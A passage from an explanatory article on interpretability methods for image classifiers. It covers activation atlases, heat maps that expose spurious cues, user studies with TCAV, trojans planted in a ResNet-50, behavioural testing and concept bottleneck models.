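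To test whether such pictures help, the researchers gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy for DINOv3, with 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs of photographs per dataset. The NABirds and CUB datasets contain photographs of birds.

| Evidence (% correct) | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
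|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Photographs with strong activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strong and weak activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Strong, weak and altered images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Across the same four datasets and two encoders, the second being SigLIP 2, the altered images improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. Adding photographs in which the feature was weak or absent had raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points without any intervention. For anyone who only wants to predict a feature's response, showing some counterexamples takes less work and is more effective.

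The interventions were also imprecise. Turning a patch feature up or down moved its activation in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. Activations of summary-token features, which Gu and colleagues changed through combinations of patch features, moved as intended in 87.0% of cases. As with other image generators, some details in the pictures may come from the second network's training.

### Noodles in a wok and tags on horses

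All of these tests begin with a concept or feature that a researcher has chosen. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder, and the best-known success for hidden layers is the activation atlas. Researchers at OpenAI and Google collected hundreds of thousands of examples of neurons active together and displayed what those combinations represent as a map of pictures. They made one version to show how a network distinguishes frying pans from woks. Much of it was as expected, with squarer shapes for frying pans and rounder, deeper ones for woks, but the wok side also contained noodles.

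The researchers then added noodles to the corner of a photograph, and this fooled the network 45% of the time. Noodles often appear with woks, but adding them doesn't turn a pan into a wok. Other changes people designed using the atlas worked up to 93% of the time. The example is convincing because the researchers turned what they saw into a prediction and tested it. But they selected this example, and it would be useful to know how often rice or salad in the same corner has the same effect.

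Heat maps have a comparable success. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, grouped the heat maps of many photographs by similarity instead of inspecting them one by one. The groups exposed a classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag in the photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

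The horse and wok cases suit different methods. A source tag is separate from the horse, so locating the evidence is almost enough to identify it. Noodles are usually inside the wok, so a bright area there could mean the noodles, the curved metal or the combination. The horse study also shows that some faults of heat maps come from how people use them. Kim and colleagues object that users have to examine each map separately to draw a conclusion about a class, but grouping the maps removes much of that work.

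### Cues that nobody mentioned to the users

Both stories are about what skilled researchers managed to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested the methods on networks with known faults. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a meaningless cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network faulty only if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time.

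When the cue was a tag that appeared in the image, the heat maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, ranged from 0.65 for plain gradients to 0.81 for guided backpropagation. But maps from networks that ignored the tag also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network, but weak evidence on its own that the network relies on the tag. TCAV gave fewer false alarms. None of the methods could reliably detect the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

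The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. They told only some participants about possible misleading cues. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table gives the medians. SmoothGrad is a saliency method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

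| Explanation | Healthy network, uninformed | Healthy network, informed | Faulty network, uninformed | Faulty network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty network. Their median rating was two points below that of informed participants with no explanation, and one point below that of informed participants who used SmoothGrad. TCAV, a hidden-layer method, clearly worked best, but only for people who already knew what kind of cue to test. All the explanations made uninformed participants slightly more doubtful. With the training images, they were equally doubtful about the healthy network, so their doubt did not help them tell the two networks apart.

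TCAV was likely to struggle with an unknown cue because it tests only the concepts a user lists. SAEs and activation atlases need no such list, but Adebayo and colleagues did not include them. In their hardest condition, they compared explanations for images without the cue, so a heat map could not highlight it, whereas the horse photographs contained the source tags. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that applies to all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some types may detect the cue.

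### Recovering planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 hidden rules, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. A smiley sticker anywhere in a photograph made the network output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork in the photograph made it output "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Four of the rules depended on giving the whole photograph a particular texture, such as elephant skin.

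The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on photographs with a sticker in them. This test favours the methods, since anyone who has such photographs has nearly found the fault. They measured how well each method's heat map matched the sticker's position, with a plain edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, the old technique of covering parts of the image one at a time, consistently beat the edge detector on both networks tested. Five other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion may have benefited from the size of the stickers, because it struggles with cues that are very small, very large or in several places.

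In the next test, nine methods generated images or selected image patches from the network, without using photographs of the trigger, and 1,000 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought people above 50% correct on average, and none worked when the trigger was a texture. People scored highest when they saw the results of all nine methods together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

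Feature visualization of hidden layers was disappointing, because pictures of the hidden neurons that contributed most to the target class helped people less than pictures of the class's own output neuron. Casper and colleagues think that the network detects a trigger through several neurons together, and that many of the pictures were irrelevant and distracting. Their way of choosing the neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary photographs and kept the ten that raised the class score most. A neuron that responds only to smiley stickers would have zero activation on those photographs, and doubling it would change nothing, so this procedure would overlook the most informative neuron.

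One of the best methods uses a hidden layer differently. It generates artificial patches that fool the network, then searches 265,457 natural image patches for those with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer and tests which of them also fool the network. This automated search reproduced nine earlier noodle-type attacks, including three from the activation atlas research. It also found that a cat in the picture can make the network mistake an envelope for a carton. People had to interpret only the resulting patches, not individual neurons.

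Casper and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from a test with only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions. Planted rules also tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find. Even so, the benchmark gives little reason to think that pictures of hidden neurons are a good way to search for unknown faults.

### Whether testing the behaviour is enough

In many of these cases, an ordinary test of the output settled the question. For example, the researchers confirmed the role of noodles by adding them to images. This suggests that users could skip the explanations and put the effort into better tests. Casper and colleagues partly agree. They say that if a user already has images that show a fault, studying the network's answers to them may work at least as well as any interpretability tool. They cite a user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in which attribution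 maps helped people less than examples from the data did. The value of weak examples in Gu and colleagues' experiment also supports this view.

Testing has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the inputs someone thought to include. After Casper and colleagues planted all 12 trojans, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. A test set of ordinary photographs would have revealed that small drop, but not that a sticker could make the network label almost any photograph a bullfrog.

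Whether behavioural testing is enough depends on how well people can sample the conditions of use. A camera that sorts parts on one production line records similar images every day, so a large test set from that line may be enough. A medical classifier used in hospitals with different scanners and labels is less predictable, so a method that suggests even a few cues to test can be useful, provided that someone then tests them.

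### Networks with readable layers by design

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin called on people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes cases and to use interpretable ones instead. For image classifiers, one version of this idea is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network first uses the image x to predict a list of concepts that people have chosen, c = g(x), and then computes the class y from those concepts alone, y = f(c). For a bird, the list might include wing colour and bill shape. A user can read the list and correct a wrong entry, and the network then recomputes the class.

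Accuracy suffers if the concepts don't determine the class. Suppose two species of gull have identical entries for every concept on the list. The final step then receives the same input for both, even if the photographs clearly differ, so with equal numbers of each it will get half of them wrong. More concepts would help, but people have to think of them and label them. Sharma points out that the relevant cues may be local, mixed together or specific to one dataset, which makes it hard to list them all.

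Designers can recover some accuracy by passing on probabilities instead of yes or no, but then extra information can leak through the concepts. Suppose the network gives "striped" a value of about 0.95 for zebras and 0.75 for tigers. Both animals are striped, but the final step can separate them with a threshold of 0.85. Someone who reads 0.75 will think the network is fairly sure about the stripes, when in effect the number means "tiger". If that person corrects it to 1, the answer changes to "zebra". Rounding every value to 0 or 1 stops this leak but also removes the accuracy gained from it.

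Interpretable designs also have practical drawbacks. Kim and colleagues note that adopting one may be expensive for someone who already has a working network. Stevens and colleagues add that concept bottlenecks let users edit only the concept layer, with no control over position in the image. They also mention later methods that convert existing networks or allow an open vocabulary. Räuker and colleagues worry that if readable networks perform worse or need more computation, competitive pressure will lead people to choose less readable ones.

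A concept bottleneck also makes only one layer readable. The layers below it are ordinary hidden layers, which may produce a high score for "striped" because of the grass that usually surrounds a zebra. To discover that, a user would need the same tests as for any other classifier, such as removing the grass from the photograph or suppressing a grass feature in a lower layer.
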